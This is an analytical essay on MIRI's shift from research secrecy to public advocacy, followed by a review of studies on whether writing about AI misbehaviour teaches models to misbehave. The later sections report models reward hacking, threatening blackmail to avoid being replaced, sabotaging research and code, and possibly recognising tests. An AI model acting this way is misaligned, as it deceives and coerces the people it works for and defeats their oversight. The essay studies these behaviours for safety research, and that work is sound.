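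MIRI had changed course before. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

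In 2017 MIRI's researchers began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small corrections. Networks trained this way are hard to understand, and MIRI wanted foundations for AI that people could inspect and direct. Soares thought the field first needed clearer concepts, and called the search for them "deconfusion". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 in the same way it confuses a ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that students can now simply learn.

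### Why safety research might help people build dangerous AI

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the danger. The first was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. To find a square root, a program using interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound, such as 4 and 9, instead of a single number, and returns bounds on the answer, here 2 and 3. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it does not make the computer faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

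The second was probability theory. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A good theory of how to aim an AI might similarly suggest new ways to build one, including to people with no interest in aiming it, which would make the theory an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

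MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. Soares wrote that it is very hard to know what ideas an insight may lead to five or ten years later, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared to delay publication for a long time. The training method behind ChatGPT is an example that supports him. Researchers published it as safety work, and its commercial value became obvious only about five years later. But that method was much more practical than anything MIRI was doing, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would consider MIRI's new research to be of only academic interest.

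He also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose possible dangers they had not yet considered. At closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Secrecy could help even when the ideas are harmless, since researchers who only fear that an idea is dangerous will also hold back. The evidence comes from the reports of people who already worried about publication, so the benefit may not extend to other laboratories.

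Soares's remaining reason was that early results were of little use to others. He compared MIRI's work to that of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares also thought that explaining MIRI's work at this stage would take time away from research.

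This is in tension with the fear of helping AI developers, because notes too confused to help safety researchers would probably also be too confused to help anyone build a more powerful AI. Soares could reply that far more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, so one of them might find a use for the notes that MIRI had missed. MIRI could also publish later if the work proved harmless, but it could not take back what it had already published. Soares did not claim that his reasons would persuade every rational person in his position.

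### How short timelines weaken the case for secrecy

Soares wrote that the danger of helping AI developers matters less if timelines, meaning people's estimates of when AGI will arrive, are short. If deep learning was already very close to AGI in 2018, there was little time for anyone to turn an abstract theory into a rival way of building it, and most of the theory's effect would come from helping people make existing kinds of AI safer.

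An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that publishing a result does 10 units of good by helping safety researchers. If AGI comes late, developers will have time to exploit the result, which does 30 units of harm. If AGI comes early, they will not. Where e is the probability that AGI comes early, the net value of publishing is

10 − 30(1 − e)

This is zero when e is two-thirds. Someone who puts e at 50 per cent gets −5 and should keep the result private, while someone who puts it at 80 per cent gets +4 and should publish. If both are certain that superintelligence is coming, they have the same p in the model of publication and disagree only about the date. Someone who thinks it will never come has no reason to fear speeding it up. The case for this kind of secrecy is strongest for people who are confident that superintelligence is coming but expect it to take decades.

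People at MIRI disagreed about timelines, though many thought short ones at least plausible, and Soares did not want to commit MIRI to a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short". He chose the policy that would do less damage if he was wrong about the date. In the example, the person at 80 per cent who publishes still accepts a one-in-five chance of doing 20 units of net harm.

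Belief in an early singularity can also support secrecy. Soares wanted to save time by not writing papers, which matters more when time is short. Short timelines weaken the fear that publishing will help AI developers, but they may also reduce the benefit to everyone else, because safety researchers have less time to build on a result. If publication does only 2 units of good when AGI comes early, e has to exceed about 91 per cent before publishing is worthwhile.

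### What secrecy cost MIRI

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and it would no longer speed up the work of outsiders who cared about the same problems. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier.

MIRI's recruitment held up well. According to *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), it had gained eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth, close to its goal of about ten. Most came through workshops where computer scientists could meet MIRI's researchers in person.

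MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2019 raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) acknowledged that several donors either disagreed with the secrecy or felt unable to judge MIRI's work without more publications. It listed seven other possible causes, including a fall in the value of cryptocurrency and changes to American tax law, but MIRI did not know how much each had mattered. Despite the secrecy, MIRI received $4.38 million in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety.

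A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors each year described the difficulty of funding secret research. Donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will attract charlatans, but refusing puts pressure on honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding. An organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. The reviewer suggested that major donors could read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

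The policy also undermined one of MIRI's checks on its progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more mathematical research, had publicly predicted how much progress it would make in five areas during 2018. When he scored the published work at the end of the year, it matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in the other three, including one where he had predicted modest progress and found limited progress. But more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the scores were a poor guide to how MIRI was doing overall. In its review of the year, MIRI (2019) announced that it would make no new public predictions, because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

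### The dispute over private reasons for short timelines

In 2019, LessWrong users argued about whether people who expect AGI soon should be allowed to keep their reasons private. A critic described an organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret in case they helped someone build it sooner. A colleague had told the critic that this was a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

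The critic thought that most of the people involved were fooling themselves rather than consciously lying. Researchers who promise quick results attract more money, which gives them a reason to believe in quick results. One example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years. It won very large European grants and was widely considered a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival can also attract money. In the 1980s some American computer scientists apparently exaggerated the threat from a Japanese AI programme to get more funding from their own government.

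A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that it had once been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. If somebody expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, explaining this encourages people to combine them. The employee also pointed out that observers can infer hidden facts from a strategy. The official claim that the American Space Shuttle would save money was implausible, so the Soviets assumed the shuttle had a secret purpose and built a copy. If it had had one, they might have discovered it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

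Another user proposed a compromise in which people would publish their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding, and share the rest. This user also pointed out that secret arguments are more likely to be wrong, because fewer people check them, and that a wrong argument is less dangerous to publish. Safety researchers who rely on a wrong argument may plan for the wrong date. The MIRI employee mostly agreed. The critic suggested that somebody with a dangerous argument could show it to a person both sides trusted, who could then tell the doubters whether the danger was real.

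These proposals seem to answer most of the objection from secrecy. An AI developer could learn almost nothing about how to build AGI from a date alone, and a trusted third person can check the reasons without publishing them. MIRI later published such estimates. It polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

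The critic also doubted there were good technical arguments for expecting AGI within 20 years. AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that this doubt is now much harder to defend, but that does not mean readers in 2019 should have believed claims whose reasons they were not allowed to see.

### From steady progress to failure

Outsiders had to rely heavily on MIRI's own reports. In December 2019 Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress". For instance, researchers would find that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but expected some reasonably soon. One forum user found this report reassuring. The user feared that, without such reports, they might learn years later that MIRI had gradually realised its research was doomed.

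A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research. Most of MIRI's other work also remained private by default.

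Soares may have been sincere both times, since researchers often feel that they are making progress until they stop. But his 2019 report gave outsiders little warning of what was coming. They could have formed their own view if MIRI had published its results.

The failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. Attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail, whether the work is public or private. If the theory was flawed, outside critics might have noticed sooner, but Soares had often found that people who read MIRI's published papers deeply misunderstood them. It is also unclear whether the secrecy protected anybody. MIRI could not get its approach to work, so publishing it probably would not have sped up AI much, although MIRI could not have known that in 2018.

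The announcement gave no technical details of what had gone wrong, so another group with similar ideas could learn that MIRI's attempt had failed, but not which mistakes to avoid. Withholding unsuccessful research can therefore waste other people's time, and Soares thought the field was short of time. He gave up on the project partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Shorter timelines had already weakened one argument for keeping the research secret.

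### The turn to governments and the public

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its general views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In MIRI's October 2023 post announcing Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive, Soares admitted that morale had been low in recent years. He added that growing awareness of AI had opened up new political possibilities.

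Bourgon explained the change of strategy in January 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

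MIRI now gave priority to an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more hopeful about such an agreement, "relatively speaking", and more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

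MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), by its communications manager Gretta Duleba, set out how the institute would seek support from politicians, their advisers and the general public. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but she thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everybody's death. Other organisations were already offering milder versions of the message, and she believed many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also asked people who had worried silently about AI for years to start talking to their friends and families about it.

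Some people inside and outside MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, added a dissenting note to Bourgon's post. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning, and that giving technical evidence to regulators and AI companies would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public. A commenter objected that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure did not show that the problem was hopeless. The commenter gave the example of physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary.

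Duleba's plans included a short book for general readers. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares later discussed at Harvard. The same year, MIRI reported in a separate introduction, *The Problem*, that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments acted aggressively and soon. They were also uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

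### What had changed

MIRI's earlier secrecy and later public warnings concerned different kinds of information. In 2018 MIRI was withholding technical ideas that might help somebody build an AI. In its later warnings, it argued that such an AI would probably kill everyone. *The Problem* explains this risk using the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might similarly treat people as obstacles. This argument does not show an AI developer how to build a stronger model.

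MIRI had never tried to keep warnings of this kind secret. In 2018 Soares praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for letting a 14-year-old skip years of confused argument about AI risk. He thought outreach could be highly valuable, but left it to others because many people were already doing it and MIRI seemed better suited to research. In the 2024 strategy posts, Bourgon and Duleba argue for speaking publicly, but they do not suggest that MIRI had been wrong to withhold its research.

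The kind of information explains why the two policies are compatible, but not why MIRI switched when it did. Its leaders already thought in 2018 that AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe, so a new belief in superintelligence cannot be the reason. They did come to expect AGI sooner, which by Soares's earlier reasoning should have made them more willing to publish technical work, but by then they had lost faith in that work. The estimates that mattered most were the chance that researchers would solve alignment in time, which fell, and the chance that governments would stop AI development, which rose slightly from almost nothing.

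MIRI's audience changed as a result. A theory of alignment is useful to a few dozen specialists, whereas an international halt needs the support of governments and therefore of voters. Warning this larger audience again risks attracting people to the technology. MIRI's answer is the title of its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the first ending of *AI 2027*, it deters only readers who accept that superintelligence would turn on its makers.

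Speaking publicly also lets outsiders check MIRI's reasoning, which they could not do with its private research. Duleba wanted to keep talking to technical experts partly because they could hold MIRI to a high standard. One commenter on the new strategy worried that if alignment research then appeared to go well, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf partly agreed, saying that if genuine progress turned out to be easier than MIRI had claimed, people should trust it less on other subjects too.

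## AI models that learn misbehaviour from writing about AI misbehaviour

Public warnings like MIRI's also end up in the text AI models learn from. A language model that has learned to predict thousands of accounts of AI deceiving people may come to treat deception as normal for an AI, and may then deceive people when told to act as one. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He proposed experiments to measure the effect and urged AI companies to act quickly if the experiments confirmed it.

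A model might learn bad behaviour from an essay even if no human reads it, whereas Roko's post and Bostrom's book needed human readers to have any effect. Earlier in 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, had already concluded that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong may make those dangers more likely.

### How a model learns what an AI is like

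During pretraining, a model learns to continue almost any kind of text, so it has to predict the behaviour of many kinds of people. News reports, research papers and films also teach it how AI systems behave. In post-training, developers teach it to play one character, a helpful assistant, by rewarding the answers they want.

Developers cannot train a model for every situation. Suppose they train one on polite conversations and then give it control of a company's email, where it reads that an engineer will shut it down. The conversations don't show what an assistant should do next. But many novels and films contain a similar scene, and the machine usually fights back. If the model relies on what it learned in pretraining, it may do the same.

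A text can do harm in this way only if it changes how the model predicts an AI will behave and the change persists through later training. Researchers have found much better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing it as intended. The researchers used an AI to write two large collections of fake documents. One described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it.

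The researchers trained several models further on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks on which they could easily cheat. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone, where a model could cheat by exaggerating the features and ignoring the faults. In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, changed similarly. One other model did not cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and the researchers could not explain why.

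Even the documents about honesty made the largest model reason more often about maximising its reward. The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and at first the largest one reasoned this way in 0.5 per cent of cases. The documents about cheating raised this to 7.3 per cent, and those about honesty raised it to 2.2 per cent. Some of the documents about honesty had explained that following the user's wishes was the best way to earn reward.

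Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through several kinds of ordinary post-training. Each almost entirely eliminated the most blatant cheating, in which a model rewrote the test that graded its code. Milder reward hacking remained slightly more common after each, though some of these differences may be noise. Companies normally apply several kinds in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effect.

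Another experiment suggests that the documents could still affect a model after their influence seems to have gone. Researchers took models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those trained earlier on the documents about cheating reasoned about reward far more often. A text might therefore have little effect by itself but still make a model respond worse to badly designed training.

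The models learned from about 150 million tokens (words and word fragments) of documents about cheating, in one block at the end of pretraining. Real warnings are a tiny part of a much larger mixture of training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had made the subject artificially prominent, and saw no immediate safety concern for the models of the time.

### Training models with more or less writing about AI

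Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to real conditions by varying the text throughout pretraining. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is small by current standards. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens. The researchers compared four versions:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
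- For the filtered model, they removed the roughly 9 per cent of the text that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-humans negatively, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Other web text took its place.
- For the negative model, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly to the unfiltered text. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- For the positive model, they added a similar amount about AI systems behaving well.

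The models were tested on 4,174 short scenarios. In each, the model had to choose between a good action and a misaligned one that offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. An AI wrote the scenarios from published material on AI safety. It based one on a passage from *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. In that scenario, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

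The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
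| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Positive documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Negative documents made the model six points worse on the main questions and no worse on the held-out ones. Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so even the model trained on negative documents showed no real preference for misbehaving.

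The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on both sets. This is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable accounts. The 14-point difference on the main questions therefore doesn't measure the effect of warnings alone.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. Even when both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice on 34 per cent of the main questions and the positive model on 9 per cent, so the effects of pretraining can last. But the negative model now did better than the unfiltered one, with or without the instruction. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model that has already learned a lot about it.

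This result weakens the case for blaming warnings, but it depended on timing. When the researchers added negative documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm outlasted post-training. Essays on the internet are normally scattered throughout pretraining, which is closer to the version of the experiment where the harm disappeared.

The post-training was also simpler than what leading companies use. Its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material, while the test concerned AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Training on examples closer to the test might have closed more of the gap. The models were too small to carry out long tasks, so the researchers measured only which of two actions a model chose.

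### Anthropic's work on blackmail

In a 2025 Anthropic test, a model working with a fictional company's emails learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The lowest rate Fortune listed for a leading model was 79 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

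1. Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Training for other abilities had produced blackmail as a side effect.
3. Safety training had left gaps, where Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for the bad behaviour. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools such as email, so it taught Claude how to answer people but not how to act on its own. Further safety training also reduced the bad behaviour in their experiments, which would be surprising if Anthropic's training had been causing it.

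In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved quite often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and far more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name. The researchers inferred that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on its general expectations of how AIs behave.

The researchers next tried to change those expectations by training a model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not mention blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some described an AI setting boundaries or coping calmly with criticism. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the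 constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries things out and developers reward what works.

Across three tests, including one for blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time before further training. Training it on thousands of very similar situations in which an AI did the right thing reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced it to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it.

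### Whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail

Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). This is a stronger claim than the one in the study, which is that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

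The experiments don't show that stories about AI misbehaviour caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about AIs behaving well, but never removed the stories about AIs behaving badly to see whether the blackmail stopped. The added stories could reduce blackmail even if it had some other cause.

A forum post from May 2026, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, suggests other explanations for the blackmail. ("Hyperstition" means an idea that helps to make itself true.) Claude might have put itself in the place of an employee about to lose his job and copied human blackmailers, who are common in fiction and the news. Reinforcement learning might have given it a slight tendency to seek power. The scenario was also contrived, and the affair had no obvious purpose except as material for blackmail, so a model trained to continue stories might have continued it with blackmail. Training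 on many stories about kind AI characters could have outweighed any of these causes.

One person who replied defended Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that because positive stories improved Claude's behaviour, text from before post-training can influence how it acts. That makes stories about evil AI a plausible cause, even if the best remedy turns out to be something else. This argument seems right, but it supports only the broad claim that pretraining matters. To test the narrower claim about stories of evil AI, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one without such text, and give both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' filtered model came closest, but it was too small for such a test.

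Anthropic reports that Claude models since Opus 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in these tests, but agents still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data. Models seem unlikely to have learned the last two behaviours from films about murderous computers.

Many people on X took Anthropic's claim to mean that those who warned about AI had caused the problem. The forum post objects that Anthropic would be to blame even if the claim were true, since it chose to build the model and train it on those stories. Most of the writers did not know anybody would use their work this way.

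### Tests on larger models

OpenAI repeated part of Tice and colleagues' experiment with the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results. Between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on positive documents, one on negative documents and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects. It left out safety training because that might have hidden the documents' effect.

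On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the positive copy did best and the negative copy did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller and mostly disappeared in conversations less like the documents. The positive copy did better on a blackmail test, and the negative copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The copies did not differ significantly on average in tasks where they acted as agents.

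In conversation, both copies trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the copy that was not. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped the models learn from later training just by making the subject of good and bad AI behaviour more prominent. If so, a warning could improve a model slightly by teaching it what misbehaviour looks like. OpenAI also says the documents may only have made the models better at recognising tests.

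In the largest stress test, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trading routes. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing AI dispatchers who follow a fairness charter even when a cheaper ship is available. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which one mattered.

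When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper ship, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Both versions of the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so their answers did not reveal the change.

This experiment helps explain why the others had conflicting results. Documents can determine a model's motives when later training doesn't settle them, but a small amount of later training can override a huge number of documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models with identical later training could adopt different values because they had first been trained on different documents. Companies' actual training covers some situations thoroughly and others hardly at all, so the effect of pretraining text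 probably varies between situations.

### The reply from the creators of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors answered the complaint about their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. They mainly argue that post-training determines an AI's values far more than pretraining does. They point out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and nothing like the Terminator. It even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. They expected post-training to matter more as companies devoted a larger share of their computing power to it.

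The experiments partly support the view that post-training can correct this misbehaviour. Post-training removed the worst effects in Hu and colleagues' study, and 164 examples reversed a model's behaviour in Baines and colleagues'. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations improved behaviour well beyond the subjects covered in training. But Claude 4 was a poor example, because it belonged to the generation of models that resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic later blamed gaps in its post-training. The argument works for situations that post-training covers, but people worried about self-fulfilling misalignment are mostly worried about situations it doesn't cover.

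The second argument is that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean", since models learn from almost everything anyone has written. A rough calculation supports this. A 30,000-word scenario is about 40,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of negative documents, the length of almost 140,000 such scenarios, and misaligned choices rose by six percentage points. If each scenario contributed equally, a single scenario would cause about one extra misaligned choice in two million questions, and none on the held-out questions.

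The calculation leaves out summaries, quotations and discussions, which add to the amount of text a famous work contributes. *AI 2027* also supplied material for at least one of Tice and colleagues' test questions. But even if the estimate were a thousand times larger, the effect would be hard to detect. A stronger objection is that many negligible contributions can add up, as they do with car exhaust. The filtered model's results suggest that writing about AI as a whole may well have an effect. But this gives a single writer little reason to keep quiet, because everyone else's writing would remain.

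Kokotajlo's group also argues that if the effect proves serious, companies should clean their training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing AI risk. Turner agrees, and after Kokotajlo commented on his post in 2025, he added a note advising people to intervene in AI training rather than in human conversations. He accepted, however, that public discussion would have a downside if the effect were strong and most developers did nothing about it.

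In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing text was less effective than adding positive documents. Filtering out 9 per cent of the data reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, while adding positive documents that made up about 1 per cent of the data reduced them to 9 per cent. Doing both reduced them to about 4 per cent. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the positive documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company could treat an existing model without starting again. The treatment also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

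Filtering out everything about how AI can go wrong would also make a model less useful to safety researchers, and a model with internet access could find the missing material anyway. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* suggests removing stories about psychotic machines but keeping essays that explain why an AI might seek power. It notes that a history of the Spanish conquest of America also teaches that the strong sometimes overpower the weak.

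The AI Futures Project finds the possibility of self-fulfilling misalignment encouraging, because it implies that a million stories of well-behaved AI would produce a well-behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues' success with stories fits this hope, but the results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues suggest it is too optimistic. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, the later examples did not demonstrate some of the charter's rules. Even with documents about the whole charter, their largest model followed those rules only 53 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without the documents.

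### Fiction, safety research and forecasts

The experiments mostly mix several kinds of writing about AI, although people who blame such writing usually have one kind in mind. Tice and colleagues' filter removed research and news as well as writing about hostile robots. The documents they added, which OpenAI also used, included imitation research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. No experiment has yet measured how much each kind contributes to misbehaviour.

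*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis of about 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA models, which found that about a third were fiction. But most novels have nothing to do with AI, and stories may be an inefficient way to teach a model how to behave. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a loyal AI companion. The rewritten novels worked much less well than more direct documents, perhaps because plot and scenery took up most of the words. Anthropic's stories worked better, but they explained the AI's reasons, and Anthropic used a more capable model. Stories about evil AI may have the same weakness as the rewritten novels.

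Safety research more closely resembles the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which stated as fact that Claude games its tasks. The effect of the AI's name in Anthropic's tests suggests a model may respond more strongly to text about a character it identifies with. A report that a particular version of Claude blackmails people could therefore influence later versions more than a novel about an imaginary robot. Careful wording may not prevent this. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found models sometimes fail to learn the "not" in a sentence, so a document denying that an AI cheats might teach a model that it does.

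The effect of a text also depends on what it implies about the behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned reward hacking also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. Reports that treat every lapse as a sign of an evil machine may do more harm than reports that describe the lapse and its cause.

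Forecasts such as *AI 2027* combine features of fiction and research. *AI 2027* presents its story as a serious prediction and explains in detail what the AI Agent-4 is trying to achieve. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if the scenario proved eerily accurate, a future AI might identify itself as the one in the story. In many of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, an AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so a text can describe the danger and still have a good influence. How the AI behaves by the end of a story may therefore matter more than whether the story mentions misbehaviour.

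### Harm with and without superintelligence

People who think superintelligence is impossible still have reason to worry about what AI models learn from text. A model that cheats on programming tasks wastes its users' money now, and one with access to email could do real damage by threatening someone. These harms belong to H0 in the publication model, though the harm from a single scenario would be tiny. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the whole effect still "pretty hypothetical".

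The worst form of this harm requires superintelligence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports Evan Hubinger's view that the problem may become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman. Training data contains many examples of harmless chatbots, but most writing about superhuman AI portrays it as a threat. Safety training would also be most limited here, because developers cannot safely train a model in a situation where it really could seize power. In the publication model, this harm is part of Hs.

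Others think a superintelligence would not need bad examples to misbehave. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that can plan could work out for itself that it should acquire them. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* compares this to a model that notices, from its knowledge of programming, that changing a test would make its code pass. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* similarly gets its goals from training that rewards success at difficult tasks. On this view, a warning adds almost nothing to the danger and might help developers notice it.

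Kokotajlo's group adds that if a superintelligence's behaviour depended on odd details of its pretraining, its developers would already have failed. They compare it to a self-driving car that chooses its destination based on everything people have written, while its passengers beg everyone not to mention Death Valley. Nobody should build such a system, but developers in a race might do so anyway, and the text it was trained on would then affect how it behaved.

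Which view is right depends on where a superintelligence's goals would come from, and experiments on current models provide little guidance. Hu and colleagues found that documents about cheating had a greater effect on the reasoning of larger models. The differences in OpenAI's larger model were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. Kutasov and colleagues have applied their methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence of how well those methods will work as models become more capable.

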